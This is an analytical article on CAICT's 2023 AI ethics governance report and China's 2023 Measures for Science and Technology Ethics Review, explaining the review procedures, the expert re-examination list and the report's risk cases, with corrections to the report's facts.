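# The CAICT Artificial Intelligence Ethics Governance Research Report (2023) and China's Ethics Review Rules

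## The report, its publisher and Chinese technology ethics policy up to early 2023

In December 2023 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), published the 24-page *人工智能伦理治理研究报告* (*Artificial Intelligence Ethics Governance Research Report*). The report covers the ethical risks of artificial intelligence (AI), how China and other countries deal with them, and what China might do next. China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (the 2023 Measures) came into force the same month. They allowed the state to require ethics review from many AI developers, which it had mostly just recommended until then.

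"Science and technology ethics" (科技伦理) is the official Chinese term for the values and rules of conduct that people must follow when they do research or develop technology. "Ethics governance" is CAICT's term for guiding AI with principles, guidelines, reviews, standards and technical tools, beyond the minimum the law requires.

### The blue book and its publisher

Two CAICT departments wrote the report: the Intellectual Property and Innovation Development Center and the Science and Technology Ethics Research Center. They call it a "blue book", a label Chinese institutes use for survey reports on a field, and say it is CAICT's first under this title. Its four chapters give an overview of AI ethics, set out the concerns, survey practice abroad and in China, and look ahead. The survey of practice fills nine pages and the outlook about four. In the foreword, CAICT offers the report as a reference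 for wider discussion. It is a research report and does not bind companies or ministries.

According to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), part of a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, CAICT's white papers show how both the academy and MIIT view a technology. They also help MIIT claim a role in fields where several parts of the party-state compete for influence, and CAICT experts have contributed to legislation such as the Cybersecurity Law. CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a brochure of its services, states that since 2013 the academy had led the drafting support for 17 national documents and 112 ministry documents. The academy lists the State Council's AI development plan among the policies it supported, and the report's own history of Chinese AI ethics begins with that plan.

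The same brochure advertises AI testing, evaluation and consulting. By August 2026 the ethics research center that co-wrote the report was preparing a service center to conduct AI ethics reviews and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). CAICT thus has an institutional interest in more ethics governance, and its arguments for it should be read with that in mind. CAICT's closeness to government is normal in the field. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces the Chinese approach to a fairly stable group of people from government, universities and companies, led by government actors.

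The report was probably not one of CAICT's flagship publications, though the evidence is weak. It is not among the eleven titles from December 2023 in CAICT's *Collection of 2023 white papers*, and its full text circulates as a repost. It also lacks a series number like the one on CAICT's later study of AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT names four of its earlier publications as groundwork in the foreword to that study, and this report is not one of them, but such lists can be incomplete.

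### What CAICT means by AI ethics, and why it wants to govern by it

CAICT defines AI ethics as the values and norms of conduct that people need to follow when they research, design, develop, provide or use AI. The wording closely follows the official definition of science and technology ethics, with "AI" in place of "science and technology". That definition appears in Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), the state news agency's text of a Party and government policy document.

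Under this definition, the report separates value goals from requirements of conduct. The goals are human wellbeing, respect for the right to life, fairness, and respect for privacy. The requirements are that AI be safe, controllable, transparent and explainable, that humans carry responsibility at every stage of development and use, and that many parties take part. The two categories can overlap, since fairness is listed as a goal but is also a requirement for a developer who has to test a model for bias.

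CAICT describes AI ethics as philosophical, technical and global:

- It is philosophical because it raises questions about the machines themselves, such as whether an AI system could be a subject or have a personality or emotions, as well as about whether its uses meet society's moral standards.
- It is technical because its topics change with the technology. Before large language models, discussion centred on discrimination, opaque algorithms, misuse and improper data collection; these models have since deepened it.
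- It is global because AI poses similar problems everywhere. Older ethical traditions differ with local history and culture, whereas CAICT sees a worldwide consensus that AI should increase human wellbeing.

CAICT begins its case for ethics governance with what it calls AI agents (人工智能体), systems that can, under certain conditions, imitate human decision-making and interact with people and their surroundings. As these systems move from assisting human decisions to making decisions without human involvement, people lose some of their autonomy. Models that converse and do professional work also unsettle people's sense of what makes humans distinctive. A system that learns and whose reasoning nobody can fully explain is harder to treat as a mere tool than a factory machine was. CAICT does not say whether such a system could be conscious or have a legal status, but it wants ethics governance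 to deepen the discussion.

CAICT next argues that the uses of technology are clearly not neutral and differ greatly in risk, though it leaves open the old dispute over whether technology itself is neutral. AI that monitors soil, light and pests on a farm carries little risk overall, while AI that profiles internet users to recommend content raises worries about privacy, surveillance and "information cocoons", in which people see only more of what they already like. CAICT thinks ethics governance suits such varied cases because it can draw on several disciplines.

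CAICT also argues that ethical norms can adapt quickly when the technology changes or an incident occurs. Government, industry and universities can all help shape them. The instruments range from broad principles to software tools, so at least one can be applied at each stage from initial research to everyday use.

CAICT concludes that ethics governance is less about the minimum duties of innovators than about achieving "AI for good" (智能向善). On this view, ethics directs attention beyond the legal minimum.

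That division works while ethics is voluntary, but it is harder to maintain once review is compulsory, as it became for many projects under the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the Chinese text of the 2023 Measures. An ethics committee that has to approve or refuse a project needs a threshold, and "increase human wellbeing" does not supply one. Whatever threshold the committee chooses then acts as a minimum duty. Norms that adapt quickly are useful as advice, but a company that needs approval wants to know beforehand what the reviewers will ask.

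CAICT could reply that only the procedure is compulsory, so a company must hold the review but the aims remain open for the reviewers to consider. This helps somewhat, but the reviewers still have to decide how far short of the ideal a project may fall. Later in the report, CAICT describes the duty to set up ethics committees but does not address this problem.

### From the 2017 plan to MIIT's ethics committee

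China took about six years to move from setting goals for AI ethics to imposing duties. CAICT traces this change to 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. The State Council warned of AI's effects on employment, law and ethics, privacy and international relations, and wanted a first set of AI ethics norms by 2025. It also called for a code of conduct for developers, an ethical framework for human-machine collaboration, and assessments of AI's potential harms and benefits.

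A national expert committee on AI governance was formed in February 2019, with members from universities, research institutes and companies. That June it issued eight principles for "responsible AI", which CAICT lists as harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and agility. The principles gave later documents a common vocabulary but had little other effect, since a developer could endorse all eight without changing a product.

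On 24 July 2019, a Party commission on reform approved the plan for a national science and technology ethics committee, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)* (2019). This separate body was to oversee the ethics of science and technology as a whole. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* calls the committee "enigmatic" and places it under the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission.

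The AI governance committee issued more detailed ethical norms on 25 September 2021. The norms, reproduced in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), consist of six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. Five of the specific requirements cover managing AI (which includes policy and oversight), four cover research and development, four cover supply and five cover use. Some are concrete enough to check. Suppliers should tell users clearly when a product uses AI and give them a simple way to opt out. To avoid bias, developers should strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms. The basic requirements include a right to halt an AI system at any time. But the norms carry no penalties and leave developers to review their own work.

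The revised Science and Technology Progress Law, in effect from 1 January 2022, made ethics requirements legally binding. According to CAICT, Article 103 gave the national ethics committee a statutory basis, the law explicitly banned research, development and applications that violate science and technology ethics, and Article 112 added legal liability.

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions). Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary on the 2026 rules, calls the 2022 Opinions the "top-level design" for what followed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, provides an English translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The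 two offices acknowledged that China's system of ethics governance was incomplete, uneven across fields and did not match the country's technological development. They set five principles: advance human wellbeing, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, control risks reasonably, and stay open and transparent.

The five principles resemble those of 2019 and 2021. What the 2022 Opinions added was an allocation of work:

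- The national ethics committee guides and coordinates, and the Ministry of Science and Technology runs its secretariat.
- Local authorities and the ministries in charge of each industry answer for ethics in their own areas.
- Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies carry the main responsibility for their own projects. Those in sensitive fields must set up an ethics committee, and the Opinions name AI as such a field, next to life sciences and medicine.

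Every scientific or technological activity requires an ethical risk assessment or a review. If a project involves humans or laboratory animals, an ethics committee has to approve it, and an organisation that cannot form a committee must commission another organisation's committee. For activities with high ethical risk, the two offices wanted a national list, compulsory registration, and for outside experts to check the committee's result. An international project has to pass review in each partner's country. Violators may have to stop the project and return the funding. They may also lose honours and professional certifications or be barred for a time from government-funded research. Party members also face Party discipline.

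The 2022 Opinions also complicate CAICT's picture of a global consensus. They aim for self-reliance in science and technology, and one of their five requirements for governance is that the ethics system fit China's national conditions. Another requirement is open cooperation with other countries, so the two offices saw no conflict between these goals. Still, governments that agree on a word like "wellbeing" can interpret it differently.

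In *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a client note from the law firm Han Kun, 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023) judged that the ethics documents issued since 2019, including the revised law and the 2022 Opinions, offered broad guidance but few workable rules. The text of the Opinions supports this judgment on procedure. It requires a list of high-risk activities to be drawn up but does not include one, and it calls for expert checks without specifying who applies, to whom, or by when.

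Individual regulators began to issue ethics guidelines and rules for their own areas. In October 2022 the People's Bank of China issued ethics guidelines for financial technology, based on seven values, including data security, fair competition and risk control. In February 2023 the National Health Commission and three other bodies issued rules for the ethics review of life science and medical research involving people. 顾 and colleagues point out that Chinese ethics review originally focused on this kind of research.

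According to CAICT, MIIT set up a science and technology ethics committee, and an expert committee to advise it, in April 2023. The public announcement seems to have come slightly later, because a news report on it in the state-run Global Times mentions early May as already past. The ethics committee took charge of supervision, inspection campaigns, education and international cooperation, and by CAICT's account it was also to organise review norms and standards for key fields, including AI. This gave MIIT, the industry regulator, its own AI ethics bodies alongside those of the Ministry of Science and Technology. The expert committee included specialists in policy, technology, management, ethics and law, and MIIT based it at CAICT. A draft of the 2023 Measures also went out for public comment in April.

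## October 2023: how the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review work

The 2023 Measures turned the general duties of the 2022 Opinions into a procedure with deadlines and voting rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology released a draft on 4 April 2023 and took comments until 3 May, according to China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023). Ten bodies adopted the final text on 7 September. The ministry published it on 8 October, and it came into force on 1 December. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is a full English translation.

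The ten bodies are the ministries of science and technology, education, industry and information technology, and agriculture; the National Health Commission; the Chinese academies of sciences, social sciences and engineering; the China Association for Science and Technology; and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. According to the cover notice of the official Chinese text, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission agreed to the Measures. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, is not among the ten, although it had similar requirements for algorithms, as Ben Jiang pointed out in *China to impose 'ethics reviews' on research covering humans, animals and AI* (2023).

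The Measures were China's first rules for ethics reviews across all fields. Jiang called them the country's first rules on how institutions should conduct ethics reviews, but the health authorities had issued rules for medical research in February. The Measures were meant to provide a common framework. *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D* (Li, 2023) described them as general measures that applied the same basic procedures, standards and conditions to many sectors.

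### From draft to final text

The basic design survived the comment period. 顾 and colleagues, the Han Kun lawyers, found no substantive change in the scope and inferred that there had been no major disagreement about it. The AI items on the re-examination list are the same in the draft, which AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) reproduces in English. Some of the changes do matter to AI developers:

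- The test for data and algorithms became longer. The draft covered data security and the principles for developing algorithms. The final text adds personal information, users' rights and an ethical risk assessment, and it applies to the use of a system as well as its development.
- Under the draft, a committee's decision on an appeal was final. The final text no longer has this rule.
- The draft gave priority to a ministry's special rules for its own field only if they were at least as strict as the Measures. Now they need only conform to the "spirit" of the Measures (Article 54), which in the view of 顾 and colleagues gives ministries more freedom to adjust the intensity of review.
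- The final text adds a plan for certifying ethics committees (Article 41).
- The draft would have taken effect on promulgation. The final text gave organisations nearly eight weeks to prepare.

### Which projects need a review

Article 2 requires ethics review for research on people, including tests, surveys, observation and work that uses human biological samples or personal data. It also requires review for work with laboratory animals, and for projects that involve neither people nor animals but may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Any work that needs an ethics review under other laws or state rules is also covered.

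An AI developer can therefore need a review without experimenting on people, because using personal data to train a model may be enough. Earlier rules already required providers of recommendation algorithms and of "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters media) to set up systems for ethics review, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's guide *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research* (2023).

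### The ordinary review

Each project starts with an ethical risk assessment, using a method written by the organisation's ethics committee (Article 9). If the project falls under Article 2, its leader applies to the committee. The application describes the plan, the likely risks and how the team would control them, an emergency plan, the funding, any conflicts of interest and the sources of the data. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, a commentary in a medical ethics journal, 周维佳, 孙悦 and 周吉银 (2024) note that few methods exist for measuring ethical risks. They suggest a drug regulator's guideline on the benefits and risks of new medicines as guidance.

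A committee has at least seven members, including specialists in the relevant technology, experts in fields such as ethics and law, people of different genders and people from outside the organisation (Article 7). At least five members must attend a review meeting, with all these categories represented (Article 14). The committee can approve a project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse it. Any decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present (Article 16). The committee should normally decide within 30 calendar days of accepting the application (Article 17). An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee (Article 18).

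周维佳 and colleagues compare this with the medical research rules, which require a majority of all committee members, and think the new rule suits small or newly founded committees better. The two rules differ little for the smallest committee, which has seven members. If five attend, both rules require four votes. In a committee of fifteen, the medical rules require eight votes, whereas four can be enough under the 2023 Measures.

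After approval, the committee checks on the project at least every 12 months and can suspend or end it (Article 19). The project leader must report changes that could alter the risks (Article 20).

Two members can handle a simplified review when the research poses no more risk than daily life or a health check-up, when an approved plan changes only slightly, or when the review is a routine follow-up (Articles 22 and 23). If the two members disagree, have doubts or reach a negative view, the case goes to a full meeting (Article 24). In public emergencies, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours, and it may not lower its standards to do so (Articles 36 and 39).

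Article 15 lists what the committee has to examine. Every project needs scientific and social value, and its risks must be reasonable in relation to its benefits. For projects with data and algorithms, Article 15(5) adds the following:

- The collection, storage, processing and use of data, and the development of new data technology, must comply with national rules on data security and personal information. The applicant also needs suitable plans for monitoring data risks and handling emergencies.
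- Algorithms, models and systems must follow principles such as fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability in their design, implementation and use. They must also meet the relevant national requirements, a clause in the Chinese text that is missing from CSET's translation.
- The ethical risk assessment and emergency plans must be reasonable, and the protection of users comprehensive and appropriate.

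The rules on data are the easiest to apply, since a committee can compare the project with existing law. For algorithms, the committee has a list of principles but no scale for judging how well a project meets them. If a diagnostic model is less accurate for older patients than for younger ones, Article 15(5) gives reviewers no way to tell how large a gap is still fair. CAICT's definition of AI ethics had left open how far a project may fall short of the ideal, and for algorithms the Measures mostly leave that decision to each committee.

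### Expert re-examination

For seven kinds of project, the committee's approval is preliminary, and a panel of outside experts must also agree. Four are in the life sciences and medicine: creating new species with major effects on health, values or the environment; growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells; altering the genetic material of human reproductive cells or early embryos; and clinical research on brain implants for neurological or mental illness.

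The other three concern AI:

- developing systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, their psychology and emotions, or their life and health;
- developing algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- developing automated decision-making systems that are highly autonomous and intended for situations with risks to safety or health.

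Zhong Lun gives three criteria for listing an activity: the technology's own risks, including how mature and controllable it is; the likelihood, severity and extent of possible harm; and whether the activity is justified and necessary. The Ministry of Science and Technology publishes the list and can change it (Article 25).

The item on public opinion could apply very widely because it sets no minimum number of users or other measure of influence. The developer of a popular chatbot or news feed would have to decide whether its product has the ability the item describes, and Article 5 assigns that decision to the developer's own ethics committee.

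Once the committee has given preliminary approval, the organisation applies to the responsible provincial department or national ministry (Article 26). That authority appoints at least five experts, none of whom may belong to the committee that reviewed the project (Article 28). The panel mainly checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and ethics requirements, and whether it assesses the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably (Article 29). The panel should consider the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science when making these checks, which could lead it to accept more risk in a field where China wants to catch up.

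Article 34 exempts an activity from expert re-examination if the state already controls it through an approval procedure or similar supervision, and if compliance with ethical requirements is both a condition of approval and part of that supervision. The organisation's own committee must still review the project. 顾 and colleagues expected the exemption to cover clinical trials that need official approval and certain uses of human genetic material, but thought only practice would show its exact limits. According to Zhong Lun, a working ethics committee had become an important criterion when AI companies registered their algorithms with the state. A company might therefore argue that registration counts as "similar supervision", but the Measures do not settle whether it does.

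### An example: an autonomous system for clinical decisions

Suppose a company wants to develop a system that sets drug doses for intensive care patients without waiting for a doctor. The system is highly autonomous and its errors could injure people, so it belongs on the re-examination list. The company has a seven-member ethics committee, which it registered on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up (Article 43).

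1. The project leader assesses the risks and applies to the committee. The application explains where the patient data come from and what happens if the system chooses a dangerous dose. The committee accepts the application and finds that the project is on the list.
2. The committee normally has 30 days for its preliminary review. If five members attend, four must vote in favour, since two thirds of five is 3.33. If all seven attend, five must.
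3. The company applies for expert re-examination and normally receives an answer within 30 days. A panel of five needs four votes and a panel of seven needs five. The two thirds are counted from the whole panel, so an absent expert has the same effect as a vote against (Article 30).
4. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion (Article 32). There is no deadline for this step. Nor is there an explicit rule that the committee must follow a refusal, but starting a listed project without passing re-examination is a violation under Article 47, so a refusal stops the project.
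5. Within 30 days of approval, the company registers the project on the national platform, with its plan and the results of both reviews (Article 44).
6. The committee checks on the project at least every six months, instead of every 12 (Article 33). By 31 March each year, the company reports on how the project is going (Article 45).

The two reviews normally take up to 60 days in total, plus the time it takes the company to prepare the second application and the committee to make its final decision. In a public emergency, both reviews should be finished within the same 72 hours. If the company later wants to use the system on children and the risks change greatly, it has to repeat both reviews.

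The exemption could let the company skip the expert panel review for a clinical trial if the state must approve the trial and makes ethics a condition of approval. It is less clear whether the exemption would also cover the development work before the trial.

### CAICT's summary

CAICT gives the Measures one paragraph. It gets the publication date and the number of issuing bodies right, and accurately reproduces the three AI items as part of a list of seven. But its statement that organisations working on AI must set up an ethics committee is too broad, because Article 4 requires one only if the organisation's research involves "sensitive" areas of science and technology ethics.

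Zhong Lun made the same mistake, so it may just come from shortening a long sentence. Jiang Chenglong (2023) had already reported the condition in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* two months before CAICT's report appeared.

The difference matters for the low-risk uses of AI that CAICT describes. On CAICT's reading, a company whose software monitors soil and pests would need its own committee, but Article 4 probably doesn't require one. If one of the company's projects needed a review under Article 2, for example because it used farmers' personal data, the company could commission another organisation's committee to do it (Article 13).

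The CAICT report leaves out the Measures' voting rules, deadlines, exemption and penalties. It also does not mention that the Measures took effect the month it was published, which companies reading it would have wanted to know.

### Weak points and safeguards

The Measures do not define the "sensitive" areas on which the duty to have a committee depends. 顾 and colleagues regretted this, because a field like AI is broad and keeps expanding. Provinces and ministries can fill the gap with their own rules (Article 53). Chongqing's science and technology bureau (2024) issued a guide that adds the management, development, supply and use of AI to the activities needing review. Local rules are clearer for local companies, but a company active in several provinces may face several standards. National rules specifically for AI followed only in April 2026.

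A more serious problem is that organisations mostly review themselves. 周维佳 and colleagues report that before the Measures, many committees stamped funding applications without a real review because deadlines left no time for one. Researchers wanted their projects approved, and some institutions deliberately avoided setting up a committee. Most institutes and companies working on AI and similar technologies had no committee.

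The Measures contain safeguards against this. An organisation must provide its committee with staff and money and protect its independence (Article 4), members with a conflict of interest must withdraw (Article 8), and anyone can report a violation to the authorities (Article 46). At least one outsider must attend each review meeting, but the Measures set no minimum share of outsiders, so at a meeting of five members, four employees can outvote the one outsider.

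Expert re-examination is the strongest safeguard because the panel comes from outside the organisation. However, a project reaches the panel only if the organisation's own committee decides that it is on the list. 周维佳 and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report such projects. Officials can use the national platform to track projects and assess risks, according to a user manual from 国家科技管理信息系统, the state information system that hosts the platform. But it contains only the listed projects that organisations have registered, so a project that a committee wrongly judged to be off the list would not appear there as a listed project.

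周维佳 and colleagues also expect different panels to apply different standards, because the procedure is new and lacks detailed guidance. As a result, some risky projects could pass while safer ones fail. They recommend more detailed standards and operating procedures, and stricter rules on experts' conflicts of interest.

The Measures define violations but leave the penalties to other laws. Organisations violate them by obtaining approval through fraud, starting work without approval, going beyond what the committee approved or obstructing a review (Article 47). Committee members are liable for falsifying documents, favouritism and neglect of duty (Article 48). Organisations are the first to investigate violations by their own staff. If the organisation itself or its head is under suspicion, a higher authority investigates instead, or the provincial science department if there is no higher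 authority (Article 49).

顾 and colleagues point to Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law as one source of penalties. Under it, the employer or the responsible authority first orders the violator to correct the problem. If there is state funding or illegal gains, the authorities can end the project, recover the funding and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation, impose administrative penalties and bar the violator for a time from state-funded research and from applying for related licences. A separate clause provides for administrative penalties against the managers directly in charge and anyone else directly responsible. Losing funding is a threat to a university laboratory that depends on public grants. An AI company that funds its own research faces only an order to correct the violation unless it has made illegal gains or the case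 is serious, although the people responsible can still be penalised.

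## December 2023: the report on AI's ethical risks and on governance abroad

An ethics committee applying the 2023 Measures has to judge whether a project's risks are reasonable, so it needs some idea of what can go wrong. CAICT lists seven risks and illustrates them with cases from three settings. The list is sensible but brief. Several of the cases contain errors, and one assumes a use of AI that nobody has proved.

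### Seven risks in two stages

CAICT starts from a draft international standard that divides the life of an AI system into eight stages, from the first idea to retirement, and reduces them to development and use. In development, it blames shortcomings in developers' technical ability and management for four risks:

- **Bias.** The training data contain prejudice or lack diversity, or the algorithm's design treats groups unfairly. The system's decisions or output then discriminate.
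- **Privacy leaks.** Developers train a model on personal data without consent, and the model later reveals some of it.
- **False output.** A large language model writes by predicting the next word from the words before it, so its output depends heavily on the earlier text and it can "hallucinate" unreliable content.
- **Unexplainable decisions.** Algorithms are so complex and opaque that nobody can explain why or how a system reached a decision.

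Three more risks arise in use, where their severity depends on the field and on how widely a company deploys the system:

- **Misuse.** As AI gets easier to use and more capable, people can employ it to mass-produce false content, write malicious code or coax harmful information out of a model.
- **Over-reliance.** Users accept a model's answers without checking them, or become emotionally dependent on it after long interaction.
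- **Harm to education and jobs.** Students let AI write their assignments, and constant direct contact with AI may affect young people's mental health. In work, the threat now reaches professionals in art, consulting and teaching, whose investment in their education loses value faster.

The report's explanation of false output is incomplete. Dependence on earlier text explains how one mistake can lead to another, but a model can also get the first sentence wrong because it learns to produce likely text, which is sometimes false.

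CAICT wants risk assessed over the whole life cycle because bias, privacy leaks, false information and unclear responsibility can start in development, in use, or in both together. (Unclear responsibility is not a separate item among the seven.) A diagnostic model, for example, might work well in the hospital whose records it was trained on but badly in another with older patients. A test before release could miss the problem, and a test after release would find it only after the training data had been chosen. The follow-up checks under the 2023 Measures provide some of this life-cycle assessment, but only for projects that needed a review.

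### What 280 incidents means

CAICT cites more than 280 AI incidents in November 2023 as evidence that ethical problems are no longer just theoretical. The figure comes from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

The monitor counts events reported in the news. The OECD announced the trial version, which CAICT used, as an automated system that scanned over a million news stories a day and also covered predictions of future threats. The 280 events therefore probably include some that had not yet harmed anyone. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor now separates "incidents", in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, from "hazards", in which it plausibly could. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure,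 violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD published those definitions in May 2024, changed its sorting method that November and has been reclassifying older entries, so the same search may now give a different number. The OECD also acknowledges that news reports capture only some incidents, and it does not verify them. CAICT's figure is good evidence that the press reported many AI problems that month, but weak evidence of how often AI causes harm or whether harm was increasing faster than press interest in AI.

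### Generated content: a fraud and two leaks

Among the risks of AI-generated text, images and code, CAICT stresses misuse, leaks of personal data and business secrets, and unsettled copyright questions. On copyright, it cites a lawsuit by American authors against OpenAI over the use of their books to train its models, and software that artists use to alter pixels invisibly so that their pictures disrupt a model's training.

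The report's example of misuse is a fraud in Canada. From 28 February to 2 March 2023, at least eight elderly people lost large sums, and CAICT states that the criminals used AI to clone voices and images. The dates and the number of victims are right. The use of AI is plausible, but nobody has established it. The Royal Newfoundland Constabulary's *RNC Take Additional Action with Investigation of Fraud Scheme* (2023), a police statement made days after the crimes, describes phone calls from a supposed grandchild in trouble and does not mention AI. CBC's *How scammers likely used artificial intelligence to con Newfoundland seniors* (2023) has "likely" in its headline. Its best evidence is that all four victims its reporters interviewed were sure they had recognised the voice, though they were frightened and the callers already knew personal details about the family. In *RNC Warn of Return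 of Grandparent Scam to the Province* (2023), police later credited the criminal network with "sophisticated research and technology" but did not specify the technology.

The trial did not resolve the question. The man who collected the money pleaded guilty in November 2025, and the local broadcaster VOCM (2025) reported that the case did not cover who had made the calls. The fraud was also carried out by telephone, so CAICT's reference to cloned images has no clear basis. Voice cloning was a recognised danger by 2023, and CAICT could have chosen a better-documented example. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Target Elderly, Leading to Financial Losses* (2023), an entry in the monitor, concerns similar scams.

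CAICT gives two examples of privacy leaks. In November 2023, researchers from Google, the University of Washington and elsewhere reported that ChatGPT could eventually output personal information when told to repeat one word many times. This fits CAICT's mechanism well, since the model had retained data from its training. CAICT's other example is from March 2023, when some ChatGPT subscribers' names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and last four card digits became visible. Cleaner training data would help against the first kind of leak but not the second, which exposed customer records of the kind any online shop holds and can leak.

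### Self-driving cars: two accidents without a dilemma

CAICT sees three problems in automated driving. Faults in software and hardware can compound each other. Responsibility is hard to assign among manufacturers, designers, software suppliers and users. And cars may have to choose between lives, as in the "trolley problem" (whether to sacrifice a few people to save more) and the "tunnel problem" (whether to sacrifice the passenger or a pedestrian). CAICT considers these dilemmas a real risk now that self-driving cars are on public roads. But in both pedestrian accidents it describes, the car did not correctly identify what was in front of it or underneath it, and neither accident involved a choice between lives.

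The first occurred in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision and relied on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk.

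CAICT's account needs four corrections:

- The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) on impact, not 69 km/h. The higher figure probably comes from the 43 miles per hour that KQED, a Californian broadcaster, gave as the speed when the sensors first detected Herzberg.
- A grand jury indicted the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, on 27 August 2020. CAICT's date, 15 September, is when she pleaded not guilty, as Fox 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty* makes clear.
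- CAICT writes that the jury recommended two and a half years in prison. Grand juries decide on charges, not sentences. Phoenix New Times' *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman* carries the prosecutor's statement that CAICT quotes but mentions no such recommendation.
- The case was already over. On 28 July 2023, more than four months before CAICT published, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

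The last correction matters most, because CAICT presents the case as an example of dividing responsibility between driver and company. The driver admitted a lesser offence and avoided prison, but a reader of the report would think she was still facing prison for homicide. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, so the criminal courts dealt only with the driver, although investigators had found serious failings at the company too. Herzberg's family reached a private settlement with Uber.

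The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. CAICT gives the dragging distance as 7 feet and the speed as 20 miles per hour, apparently swapping the two figures. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned, and gives about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

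CAICT calls this a problem of algorithm design, and the reconstruction supports that. The car misclassified the collision as a side impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the situation. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the system did not identify them. The car stopped early only because it detected its wheels slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Koopman also disputes that the first contact was unavoidable, arguing that braking as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented it.

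Cruise then left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. CAICT could not have known that outcome, but its scheme has no entry for a company that conceals an accident. Whole-life-cycle assessment depends on honest reports from the companies that run the systems.

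### Medicine: a rule that already existed

In medicine, CAICT worries about diagnosis without human supervision, leaks of sensitive health data, and hospitals adopting large models they do not fully understand. As an example, it cites draft rules issued by Beijing's health commission in August 2023, which would have barred AI software from replacing doctors in online consultations or automatically generating prescriptions.

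Liang (2023), in *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions*, confirms that the draft existed and reports on its 41 articles, and Zhang (2023), in *Beijing to Toughen Rules on Online Diagnosis and Treatment, Ban AI-Generated Prescriptions*, gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. CAICT presents both bans as a local proposal, but they had applied across China since February 2022. The National Health Commission's *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）* (2022), issued jointly with the authority for traditional Chinese medicine, bars AI from standing in for a doctor in Article 13 and prohibits automatic prescriptions in Article 21. It also requires provinces to write their own implementing rules.

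The ban requires a doctor to issue each prescription, but a busy doctor could satisfy its wording by approving whatever the software suggests. That would be the over-reliance that CAICT itself lists. In the Uber accident, a human was also in place to catch the machine's errors, and the NTSB faulted the company for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. CAICT does not connect the two cases, although doing so would have strengthened its argument for human supervision.

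The medical case is also the only Chinese one, and it is about a precaution. All the accidents, leaks and lawsuits in CAICT's case boxes come from North America. A Chinese ethics committee would have learned more if the report had included a few domestic failures.

### Loss of control and weapons

CAICT says little about humans losing control of advanced AI systems. In the report's opening chapter, CAICT notes that self-learning systems may create uncontrollable risks, but it does not develop the point. It does not include loss of control among the seven risks or suggest a test for it. CAICT also does not mention AI helping people with biological or chemical weapons. Its examples of misuse are false content, malicious code and "bad information", a phrase too vague to lead a reviewer to check for pathogens or toxins.

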